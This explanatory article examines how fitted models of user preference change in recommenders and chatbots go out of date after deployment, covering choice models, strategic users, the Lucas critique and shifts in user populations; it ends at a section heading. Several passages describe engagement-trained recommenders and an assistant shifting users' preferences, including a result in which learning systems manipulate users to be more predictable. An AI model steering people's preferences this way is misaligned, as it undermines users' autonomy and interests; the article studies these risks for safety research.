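# How Deployment Makes Learned Models of User Preference Change Go Out of Date

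## What is a model of preference dynamics, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

A preference dynamics model is a statistical model that predicts how a person's preferences will change in response to what an AI system shows or tells them. Engineers fit it to records of past interactions, such as which videos a site offered and which ones people watched. The idea came from research on recommender systems, the programs that pick the posts, songs or products a user sees, and researchers now apply it to chatbots too. AI safety researchers use these models mainly for forecasting. For example, a company can test whether a new recommender would push people towards more extreme political content by first running it on simulated users whose preferences change as the model predicts.

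The model describes people as they were when the data was collected. After deployment, new people arrive and others leave, and those who stay get used to the system, learn how it works or come to depend on it. The fitted model stays the same. Staleness is the accuracy it loses because its users, or the rules by which their preferences change, no longer match the data.

### Why forecast preferences before deployment

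A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show or say. Many recommenders learn their policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward, here the user's long-term engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a policy can raise its reward by moving people towards those preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that designers should estimate such shifts before deploying a policy, because testing it on real people would expose them to its influence. They proposed using logs to learn how users change, instead of writing the rules by hand as earlier simulations had done.

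The same worry applies to assistants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging her, and Alice ends up content with a diet she had wanted to avoid. To say that the assistant influenced her, one has to compare how her preferences changed with how they would have changed had it done nothing. Nobody observes both for the same person, so at least one has to come from a model. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat alignment itself as the control of preference trajectories, which requires some account of how the controller's actions affect people.

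Chatbot developers already build something close to a model of preference dynamics. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate the human side of logged conversations, then used this simulator to train assistants by reinforcement learning. In a study with 283 participants, the resulting assistant won 58% of comparisons with the untrained one. An assistant trained with a language model that merely role-played a user won 51%, which is no better than chance. The logs ran from April 2023 to May 2024 and recorded people talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so an old user model can still be useful. But the win rate measures whether people liked the replies, so it is weak evidence about whether the simulator could forecast a change in what they want.

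### How the fitting works

The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues starts from a log of users' interactions with a recommender. At each step, the recommender shows a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The log records each user's sequence of slates *s* and choices *x*, but not the preference state *u*, which is what the user prefers at a given step. The method represents *u* and each item as vectors, or lists of numbers. An item's value to the user is the dot product *x·u*, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction.

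Getting from observed choices to hidden preferences takes an assumption about how people choose, the choice model. Carroll and colleagues use a logit model:

P(pick *x* | slate *s*, preference *u*) ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β *x·u*)

The number β measures how consistently people pick what they value most. At β = 0 they pick at random, and at a high β they nearly always take the best item. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption nearly unavoidable. The standard algorithm for learning both the hidden changes and the rule of observation at once requires the changes to be linear and the number of hidden dimensions to be known, and neither condition is likely to hold for people.

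Next comes the training. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes in a user's slates and choices so far and puts out a probability distribution over the user's next preference state. The choice model turns that distribution, together with the next slate, into a probability for each item:

P(next choice | history, next slate) = Σ over *u* of P(next choice | *u*, next slate) × P(*u* | history)

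Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the items people picked. The training data doesn't include people's true preferences. The network estimates a distribution over preferences only as an intermediate step in predicting choices, and in principle several different distributions could yield the same choices. The transition law, the rule by which a preference state changes after an interaction, is implicit in the network's weights, which determine how the output changes when another slate and choice are added to the history.

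To forecast a new policy's effect, the program starts from a real user's history and computes the distribution over the user's next preference state. The new policy picks a slate, and the program draws a simulated choice and adds both to the history as if they had happened. Repeating this up to the chosen horizon gives one possible future, and averaging over many futures gives the forecast.

Real preferences can't be observed, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were known. Each preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees, and it changed by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be convenient. The data were 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, gathered under a mixture of policies. The network estimated preferences almost as well as exact inference using the true rule.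 The network also reproduced the overall drift under a purely random recommender, which was similar but not identical to the policies in the data. Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders on the simulated users with a penalty for moving preferences, a kind of safeguard that a stale model could weaken.

### What the method takes for granted about its users

Carroll and colleagues describe each simulated future as equivalent to "sampling a user" from the users in the data. A forecast for the whole population therefore describes the population that supplied the log. The transition law depends on the user's internal state and the slate, but not on the date, so the model predicts that someone in a given state will respond to a given slate next year as people did when the log was made. Every artificial user also picks something from every slate and stays for all ten steps. Carroll and colleagues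 note that an extra "choose nothing" option would relax the first condition. It would not cover users who leave for good, and the experiment includes none.

The network also has to predict behaviour after sequences of slates that no earlier policy produced. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many varied policies will be diverse enough for this. Where they are not, the forecast is wrong from the first day, so the error is not staleness. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One product recommendation leads to a purchase 80% of the time and another 20%, and the old agent made each equally often. A common way of building simulators labels each logged conversation with its outcome and trains the simulator to produce conversations that match a given label. Half the old conversations ended in a purchase, so half the simulated ones do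 too, even when the new agent always makes the better recommendation and the true rate is 80%. The users have not changed. The simulator learned a purchase rate that depends on the old agent's recommendations as well as the users' behaviour, so newer logs from the same agent would not help.

### Four things that can be out of date

A model that was sound when it was fitted can later go out of date in any of the four components its forecasts depend on, even if the others stay accurate: an estimate of each user's current preferences, a transition law, a choice model and a mix of users. Tennenholtz and colleagues propose a similar division for simulated chatbot users: an initial state, a profile that governs how the state reacts to the agent, and a separate rule that turns the state into words.

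The preference estimate goes out of date fastest and is the easiest to repair. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI assistants keep it current. The benchmark contains 200 composite users, each resampled from the pooled social media activity of about ten real people, with more than a million recorded events over 30-day windows. Users kept returning to 77% of the 1,554 sustained interests traced, while 13% faded, 8% were newly emerging and 1% were short bursts. In one test, the assistant was asked a question after a short-term interest had expired, and the researchers checked whether its answer still relied on that interest. GPT-5.5 with a text memory that it wrote and revised itself used the expired interest in 25.7% of cases. With Mem0, a commercial product that stores facts and retrieves the ones that look relevant, the rate was 51.4%. Coding agents that could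 search the user's whole history used it in 37% to 40% of cases. Some answers centred on cruise planning or car shipping that the user had finished with. Because GPT-5.5 inferred the preferences from hashtags and the users are composites, the percentages are better evidence about the assistants than about how fast real people change.

An outdated estimate of a user's preferences can be worse than no estimate. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) simulated moderate preference drift in ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. Models that received no updates after the drift scored 0.480 at picking responses, while picking at random scored 0.537. Updating from each new rating restored performance. Yet these updates, like a better memory in PersonaMem-v3, improve only the record of what the user likes now. Neither system contains a transition law, so neither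 can forecast how its own answers will affect what the user likes later.

A hypothetical example shows why new observations do not change the fitted law. Suppose a user's interest in a topic is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the law predicts that a week of heavy exposure will add 0.10. Since the law was fitted, the user has grown tired of such content, and the true increase is now 0.04.

| | Forecast made a week earlier | True value | Error |
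|---|---|---|---|
| After week 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| After week 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| After week 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Each week new clicks reset the estimate to the true value, but the forecast is off by the same amount every week. Over a longer horizon these errors add up, so a five-week forecast from the starting point gives 0.80 when the true value is 0.50. This could be tolerable in a recommender that only chooses what to show today, but not in a safeguard against manipulation, which depends on the long forecast.

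A network that takes in the whole history can partly avoid this problem. If the log contained both people whose preferences shift quickly and people whose preferences shift slowly, the network can infer from a run of small shifts that this user is one of the slow ones, and adjust its forecast without refitting (estimating the model again on newer data). This works only for kinds of user that the log contains. The example also shows that the line between state and law depends on how the model is built. If the internal state included the number of items seen, tiredness would be one more state under an unchanged law. But a network trained on ten-step trajectories cannot learn what happens after a thousand items, so in practice the tired user behaves like someone with a new law.

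The choice model can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a user values one item 1 unit more than another. With β = 1, the logit formula predicts that the user will pick the better item 73% of the time. If a clearer page layout then raises β to 2 while the preference stays the same, the user will pick the better item 88% of the time. Fitting a model with β still set to 1 would then give a value gap of 2 units, so the preference would appear to have doubled in strength. Carroll and colleagues found that their method still worked with a moderately wrong β, though larger errors made it perform worse. The error in predicting choices rose with the error in β, which is helpful because a company can measure prediction error on real data.

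The last of the four is the mix of users. In composition drift, the share of each kind of user changes, so the model can give the wrong average even if it is right about every user. Its counterpart, within-user drift, is a change in how the same user responds to the system.

### Drift that the system causes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. They contrast this with a program that predicts car crashes, which is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, a change it did not cause. They also distinguish a change in a recommender's user base from a change in a given user's interests, so what caused a drift and what kind of drift it is are independent questions.

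| | The system causes it | It would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Composition drift | Inflammatory content drives moderate readers away | A rival service closes and its users move over |
| Within-user drift | Clickbait wears out users' trust, and they stop reacting to it | A teenager grows up and becomes less sensitive to peers |

Any change in a user's interests is a source of error for a program that only predicts clicks. A preference dynamics model is built to predict such changes, so a shift it predicted correctly does not make it stale. The table's lower row therefore lists changes in how people respond, which the fitted law would miss.

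How long retraining helps depends on what caused the drift. The crash predictor has no effect on the seasons, so retraining it on winter data will work until spring. When the system itself causes the drift, retraining leads to a new policy, which changes users' preferences again. This loop is the subject of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.

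Krueger and colleagues add that a learning system can raise its accuracy by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In their small test of this, a program has to predict two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best guess is always zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. When an outer loop periodically replaced the worst-performing copies of the program with the best, many runs learned the manipulative guess. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. They built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result is about the incentive and leaves open how large the effect would be on a real site.

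### Splitting a change in the average

Monitoring often yields a single number, such as how far the average user's preferences move in a week under the current policy. When that number changes, one would like to know how much is composition drift and how much is within-user drift. Demographers have long used a simple piece of algebra for comparing rates between populations, and it applies here. Let *p*ₖ be the share of users in group *k* and *m*ₖ that group's mean response, with a prime for the later values. Then

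change in average response = Σ (*p*′ₖ − *p*ₖ) *m*ₖ + Σ *p*′ₖ (*m*′ₖ − *m*ₖ)

The first sum gives composition drift by changing the shares while holding each group's behaviour at its old level. The second changes the behaviour while holding the shares at their new level. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a case where the second sum is zero, because two groups of listeners have fixed tastes and only their arrival rates respond to how well the recommender serves them.

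Here is an invented example in which both sums matter.

| | Share before | Share after | Weekly shift before | Weekly shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The average has risen by 0.06 because the mix of users changed, although the rise could look like people becoming easier to influence. Composition drift contributes (−0.4 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.30) = +0.08, and within-user drift contributes 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.02. Group B responds exactly as before, and group A has become harder to influence.

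The stale model predicts 0.14, while the true value is 0.20. Reweighting the model's old group figures to the new shares, without refitting, gives 0.22, which is much closer but too high. Correcting the remaining error requires new data on how group A responds.

The size of each part depends on a convention. Measuring composition drift with the new behaviour and within-user drift with the old shares instead gives +0.10 and −0.04. The total and the signs stay the same, but anyone who reports only one part should state which convention they used.

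A deeper difficulty is that the answer depends on how users are grouped. Suppose group A starts with equal numbers of two kinds of people, one shifting by 0.15 a week and the other by 0.05, which gives the average of 0.10 in the table. If all the faster ones leave and an equal number of new people join group B, group A falls from 80% of users to 40% and its average drops to 0.05, as in the table. No individual has changed in this version, so the whole rise of 0.06 is composition drift. The group averages are the same in both versions, and only records that follow the same people over time could show which one happened.

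## Why can users who anticipate a system break the pattern it learned?

People act on what they expect a system to do, so their behaviour can change as soon as their expectations do, even if their tastes stay the same. In 1696 King William III of England began taxing houses by their number of windows, which was a good guide to a family's wealth. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), owners responded by bricking up their windows, and one row of houses in Edinburgh had no bedroom windows at all. The families were as rich as before, but the number of windows was now a worse guide to their wealth.

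In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind against forecasts of how people will behave under a new policy. A preference dynamics model makes such forecasts, where the policy is a new recommender or chatbot.

### Lucas's argument

Economists at the time fitted models to past data and used them to predict the effects of new taxes or interest rates. Lucas objected that the fitted numbers reflected how people behaved given their expectations of the old policy.

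Suppose a government has occasionally paid a one-off tax rebate of $1,000. Households spent $200 of each rebate and saved the rest, because they did not expect another. A model fitted to this history has a spending rate of 0.2. The government then promises the same rebate every year, and households spend $900 of it because they now count it as regular income. The model still predicts $200. It described the old data correctly, and households still want to spread their spending over time, but the rate of 0.2 only held while they expected rebates to be rare.

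*A Lucas Critique Compliant SVAR model with Observation-driven Time-varying Parameters* (2021) sets out Lucas's notation, in which λ is the policy and θ is the fitted parameters of behaviour. An ordinary model treats θ as a constant, while Lucas wrote it as a function of the policy, θ(λ). In the example, θ is 0.2 under rare rebates and 0.9 under yearly ones. Lucas's summary, quoted in the lockdown study *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021), was that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Lucas saw the task as estimating the whole function θ(λ), which is hard because data from a single policy give only one point on it.

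*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that fitted parameters can also shift for reasons that have little to do with expectations. For example, people get bored or form habits without anticipating anything. Lucas's argument covers the changes that come from people looking ahead.

### Why a dynamic model does not escape the argument

Hardt and Recht argue that describing change does not make a preference dynamics model safe. The models Lucas criticised were also dynamic, and the economists who built them knew the mathematics of control well. A survey from the same year opens by asking whether the theory that guides airplanes and spacecraft could also help control inflation and unemployment. In Hardt and Recht's reading, Lucas asked how anyone comes to know a dynamic model, since acting on it can disrupt the facts from which its builders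 derived it.

An airplane responds to its rudder in the same way whatever the pilot plans to do next, so engineers can measure the response under one autopilot and use that measurement to design another. But a household's response to a rebate depends on whether it expects a second one, so a response measured under one rebate policy may not hold under another.

Carroll and colleagues' method assumes that a user in a given state who sees a given slate will respond the same way under a new recommender as under the old ones. This assumption can hold for users who look ahead, but only if their state includes what they expect the recommender to do.

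### Simulated users with expectations

After each slate, the simulated users in that work form a belief about future slates by cubing each item type's share and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a slate is 60% cooking and 40% travel, the user expects future slates to be 77% cooking, since 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. Carroll and colleagues base this on availability bias, the tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind.

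The user then moves towards preferences that would suit the expected content. The value of adopting a new preference *u*′ when the current one is *u* is

value of *u*′ = expected value of [*w* (*x·u*) + (1 − *w*)(*x·u*′)]

Here *x* is an item the user expects to choose from future slates. The weight *w*, which is 0.9 in the experiments, measures how much the user still cares about satisfying the current preference. A preference with a higher value is more likely to become the user's next one. A user who expects future slates to contain mostly cooking therefore drifts towards liking cooking, because that preference will be convenient.

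The fitted network forecast preferences well without explicitly representing these beliefs, because each belief depends only on the current slate, which is in the log. Two users who have just seen the same slate expect the same future, so a network that takes slates as input can reproduce the belief's effect.

It also helped that the simulated users form beliefs by the same rule under every recommender. In half of the training data, the recommender picked its slates at random, so the current slate could not predict the next. A person who noticed this would have stopped using it to form expectations, but the simulated users kept expecting similar slates. Real people might also notice when a new recommender keeps showing one kind of content, start to rely on it, and change their preferences faster than anyone in the log did. In Lucas's terms, θ would have changed with λ. The experiment could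 not detect this problem because its users never revise their rule. Carroll and colleagues warn that beliefs about the world may affect real people's preferences, and that capturing this could take far more data and more varied data.

### Telling a hidden state from a changed law

Whether a history-based model can cope with a belief depends on whether the history reveals it. Let *h* be a user's history of slates and choices, and *b* the user's belief about what the system will do. What the network learns is

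P(next preference | *h*) = Σ over *b* of P(next preference | *h*, *b*) × P(*b* | *h*)

The network never observes *b*. Its forecasts stay accurate if both factors on the right stay as they were in the log, which means that people with the same history must still hold the same range of beliefs and respond to them in the same way. One test is to compare how users from before and after some event respond to the same slate, given matching histories. If the responses match, the belief was a hidden state that the model could learn. If they differ, the transition law or the choice model that the network fitted no longer holds, even if people reason exactly as they did before.

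| Source of the belief | Does the history reveal it? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Recent slates, by a fixed rule | Yes | A hidden state, learnable if the log has similar runs of slates |
| Months of use, when the log covers ten steps | Only in part | A hidden state in principle, a changed law in practice |
| News or friends, during the logged period | Sometimes, through earlier choices | A hidden state if those choices give it away, otherwise part of an average |
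| News or friends, after the fit | No | A changed law |

Suppose a newspaper reports that a video site ranks videos by watching time and ignores likes. Two users have identical histories, but only one has read the article, and that user now closes dull videos sooner. If the article came out years ago and a steady tenth of users had read it, the log contains readers of the article and the network's average includes them. The network may even be able to distinguish them by their habit of closing videos early. If the article comes out after the network is fitted, the network will keep predicting the old behaviour, and a larger log from the old period would not help. Adding the article's date as an input would help only if the log included data from both before and after that date.

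### Evidence that people steer their recommendations

Designers of recommenders usually assume that a user's reaction depends on the item shown, not on the algorithm that chose it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) calls this the exogeneity assumption and argues that it rarely holds, because users can be strategic.

To test whether users behave strategically, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, first define two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each item in the way they enjoy most at that moment. A strategic user chooses responses that maximise total enjoyment over all the remaining steps, given a belief about how the algorithm will react. With one step left, the two behave identically. Only strategic users' behaviour should therefore vary with what they believe about the algorithm and with whether they have future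 recommendations to influence. The belief does not have to be true, so in this model a false rumour could change how people behave even if the algorithm stays the same.

The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people, then analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random throughout, so nobody's behaviour affected what they heard. At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and told a third group neither.

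| What participants heard | Comparison group | Difference in songs liked or disliked per session |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm attends more to likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm attends more to listening time | No information | −3.0 |
| Personal recommendations will follow | Study of general taste | +3.6 |

Each difference has a standard error of 0.7. People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while people told that listening time mattered rated 6.4, so a single sentence of instructions nearly doubled the number of ratings. Those who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. This is consistent with people giving up some enjoyment now to teach the algorithm faster.

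Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the message about listening time reduced likes even though it didn't mention them. This is some evidence against that explanation, though the message could also have drawn attention away from the buttons. The effect of promising participants recommendations is harder to explain this way, because each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and it didn't indicate which actions counted.

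The results also show limits to people's planning. The researchers found no strong evidence that participants who were promised recommendations responded more strongly to information about the algorithm, even though they had more to gain from using it. These participants gave more ratings whatever they had heard about the algorithm, perhaps out of habits from other music services. Strategic behaviour also varied between groups. The promise led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants. It led frequent users of Spotify and similar services to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for infrequent users. A single correction for strategic behaviour would therefore fit some users badly.

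In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in daily life, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some participants said they avoid liking a song so that they don't get a flood of similar ones, browse in private mode, or keep several accounts. One reported playing unwanted music to mislead the algorithm.

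*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposing view, expecting users to behave mostly non-strategically. It predicts that any strategic behaviour will be limited by how far ahead people reason, and will be fairly cooperative, such as supporting a favourite artist. The weak planning in the music experiment fits the prediction of limited strategy. But even cooperative steering misleads a model that treats clicks as direct evidence of preference, and small changes in wording had large effects in the experiment. The experiment covered only music, and participants were told how the algorithm worked, which real platforms seldom explain. It therefore shows that many people will adapt their behaviour when given a belief about an algorithm. How often such beliefs change in ordinary use is still an open question.

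People with unusual tastes have the most reason to steer what a system recommends. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that compresses users' tastes into a small number of dimensions. If everyone reveals their tastes truthfully, and the compression falls within a certain range, the majority get their favourite items and the minority get popular items they dislike. The minority's tastes account for less of the data, so the compression discards them. The paper then examines when users can do better by acting together. If a group did begin to act together, its members' earlier histories would contain no sign of the change for a model to learn from.

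Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, also found in a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a two-stage game. The system commits to a policy and shows new users some content, then treats their choices as noisy signals of their tastes. In this game, people can exaggerate what sets them apart. For example, a jazz fan who also enjoys hit songs may avoid the hits early on, because playing one would not help the system find jazz for them.

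An abstract for a talk on this work at Caltech's Linde Institute lists three ways to improve recommendations for strategic users, one of which is to tell them that the system will not base recommendations on content that everyone likes. If that works, the jazz fan can play hits again. A preference dynamics model fitted to older logs would then show a sudden move towards mainstream taste, although the fan's taste has not changed. A remedy for strategic behaviour can therefore make a fitted model go out of date.

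### How a strategic click misleads the choice model

One participant in the music experiment hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a "like" anyway, hoping to hear similar bands. A choice model that treats likes as sincere would infer that this person enjoys the song.

Under the logit formula, the error can be large enough to reverse the estimated preference. Suppose a user values a cat video 1 unit more than a travel video. As before, a sincere user with β = 1 would pick the cat video 73% of the time. But this user fears that one click will fill the feed with cats, which lowers the appeal of clicking on the cat video by 2 units. The difference in appeal is now 1 − 2 = −1, so the user picks the cat video only 27% of the time. A sincere choice model fitted to these clicks estimates that the user values the cat video 1 unit less than the travel video.

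| | True value gap | Steering term | Share picking the cat video | Inferred value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | −2 | 27% | −1 |
| The site announces that single clicks no longer shape the feed | 1 | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| Instead, the user grows fonder of cat videos and more worried about a flood | 3 | −4 | 27% | −1 |

After the announcement, the inferred preference rises by 2 units while the true preference does not change. In the last row, the true preference rises by 2 units but the inferred one stays the same. The second error is worse for anyone trying to detect manipulation, because it hides a real change in preferences.

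Checking the model's predictions would not expose either problem while beliefs stay constant. At first, the fitted model correctly predicts that the user will pick the cat video 27% of the time. This makes the problems harder to catch than the wrong values of β that Carroll and colleagues tested, which raised the prediction error. The clicks determine only the sum of the value gap and the steering term, and many pairs of numbers have the same sum, so more clicks under the same beliefs would not separate the two terms. Randomly changing what users believe, as the music experiment did with its messages, would help because it alters the steering term but not the value gap.

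The same problem can affect ordinary product tests. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tries out a new algorithm and sees more likes. Users may like the new recommendations less and be giving more likes to correct them, so the platform could be wrong to conclude that they prefer the new algorithm. Users can also steer a chatbot that stores memories or learns from ratings. Someone might praise a mediocre answer to encourage its style, or avoid mentioning an illness so that it doesn't come up in every later conversation. We can't tell from the music study how common this is, but a simulator trained on such conversations would learn users' attempts to steer the chatbot along with their preferences.

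### Two replies and their limits

Economists have given two main replies to Lucas. One is to model the motives behind behaviour, in the hope that these stay stable when policies change. Hardt and Recht call this programme microfoundations. In the rebate example, an economist would model how the household wants to spread its spending and what income it expects, then work out that a yearly rebate leads to more spending. For a recommender, an engineer would model what users enjoy, how they form expectations and how they try to steer it, then calculate how they would behave under each new policy.

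*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) argues that microfoundations do not resolve the Lucas critique, and that Lucas overstated it by treating a difficulty in estimation as an impossibility. The difficulty arises when a policy reacts to the thing it influences. A recommender shows more politics to people who click on politics, so its log mixes the effect of exposure on interest with the effect of interest on exposure. Slates chosen at random can separate the two. Companies can randomise in ways that central banks cannot, which is encouraging for preference models. But random slates measure how people respond given their current expectations. Learning how expectations respond to a new policy requires experiments that change expectations too and last long enough for people to notice.

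The other reply is to make only small changes. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2003) call an intervention modest if it does not significantly shift people's beliefs about which policy is in force. They found that many interventions the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that an accurately identified linear model can forecast their effects reliably. Such interventions can still have sizeable effects on the economy. Harrison (2014) applies the same standard to announcements about future interest rates and trusts the estimated effects only when an announcement is unlikely to change beliefs about how policy works.

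Leeper and Zha judge a change's modesty by a statistic that shows whether its direct effects are improbably large compared with their usual variation. For a simplified version in a recommender, suppose the share of political posts in a feed averages 20% and varies independently from week to week, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A week at 24% is unremarkable, since about one week in six is at least that high. But eight weeks in a row at 24% total 32 points above average, while the standard deviation of an eight-week total is only 4 × √8 ≈ 11.3 points. An excess that large would arise by chance about once in 400 such periods, so an attentive user could reasonably conclude that the site had changed its policy.

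The persistence of a change therefore matters as well as its size. Wang (2026) likewise argues in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* that large, persistent changes in interest rates in one direction are the most likely to make people revise their beliefs. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) faced this problem in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* when they calculated the best path for US interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. Following it would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they concede that it is less credible that the public would be surprised every time.

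Their alternative is to announce the path in advance, so that people's expectations become part of the plan. A company could likewise tell users what a new recommender will do before switching it on, but it would then need to know how people respond to such announcements. Wang notes that such forecasts are consistent with people's expectations by design but typically require evidence from a wider range of past policy changes.

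Small changes suit a company that is adjusting an existing recommender. They give much less protection when a system trained to maximise long-term engagement keeps pushing users in one direction, which is the case that worries safety researchers. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender trained this way without a penalty gathered users into a narrow region of preferences far from where they started. Real users would have good reason to notice and respond to such a strong push, and the older logs would not show how they would respond.

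## How do arriving and departing users change the population?

Composition drift, the change in a system's mix of users, happens because new people sign up and some kinds of user leave sooner than others. A company can study new users, but those who leave stop producing data, so their effect is harder to see.

### How ChatGPT's users changed

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own records to study who adopted ChatGPT and what they used it for. Between its launch in November 2022 and July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults adopted it. The early users were mostly men. About 80% of weekly users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. Typically feminine names rose from 37% of the names that could be classified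 in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

People also used it differently over time. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Among work messages, requests for technical help, such as programming and calculation, fell from 18% to just over 10%.

CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion in late September. If the two figures count the same products, at least a quarter of September's weekly users were not among February's. The share is larger if some of February's users had left.

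The newcomers also live in different places from earlier users. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the number of daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold in a year, and that India now had over twice as many users as the United States. The share of US voters who use AI tools at least weekly rose only from 36.5% to 38.9% over the second half of 2025. A model fitted to American users in mid-2025 might therefore still have roughly the right mix of users for America but be badly wrong about users worldwide.

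Newcomers can explain only a little of the rise in non-work messages. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they first signed up and found that later groups sent a slightly larger share of non-work messages. If the newest group's share were 5 points above the oldest group's, for instance, replacing every old user with a new one would raise the average by only 5 points, but the actual rise was 20. Most of the rise must have happened within the groups, among people who had already joined.

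### Three months of Claude

Anthropic (2026) compared people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in November 2025 and February 2026. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Use also became more varied, as the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Anthropic describes this as a typical adoption curve, in which early adopters favour a few high-value uses such as coding, and later adopters bring a wider range of tasks.

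The company also gives two explanations that involve no new kind of user. Students in some countries were on holiday during the February sample, and programmers were moving their coding from the chat website to Anthropic's interface for developers, which the percentages above leave out. A rough calculation shows how far these could go. By subtraction, work made up about 46% of conversations in both months. Suppose that personal conversations stayed constant while the other two kinds became less common:

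| | November | February, in this scenario | Share in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 35 | 35 | 42% |
| Work | 46 | 38 | 46% |
| Coursework | 19 | 10 | 12% |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 100% |

The last column matches the published shares, even though nobody in this scenario has started using Claude for anything new. The scenario is only an illustration. Anthropic also reports that a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users, but how much of the change those users caused can't be determined from the percentages.

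In a later report, from June, Anthropic (2026) found that the personal share rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, twice the change seen over the three months. The earlier samples each covered seven days, so weekends should not explain that change, but the calendar clearly has large effects. The fall in concentration was not part of a steady trend either, since Anthropic had reported a slight increase in the top ten tasks' share just before it.

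### Why early adopters may be a poor guide

None of these figures measures how people's preferences change. If men and women respond to a chatbot the same way, a model fitted mostly to men stays accurate as women join. The change in the mix of users matters only if the new users have different transition laws or choose differently.

A chatbot may have more influence on what people come to want when they use it for personal matters, because its answers are harder to check. A programmer who asks for a bug fix can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave a partner has no such check. This is a plausible guess that the adoption studies did not test.

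If later users do differ from early adopters, a model's forecasts for them are likely to be worst when they first join. A network like that of Carroll and colleagues can adjust to an unusual user only through that user's history. A newcomer has almost no history, so the forecast will be close to the one for the average user in the log, who is an early adopter.

Forecasts are also less reliable when the log contains few people like the newcomers. Suppose that 2% of a log's 10,000 users came for personal advice and that such users later make up 40% of the population. Reweighting the log to the new mix corrects the proportions, but 200 people then determine 40% of the forecast. The sampling error of an average over 200 people is about seven times that of an average over 10,000. If nobody in the log came for advice, reweighting can't help.

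### Badly served users leave

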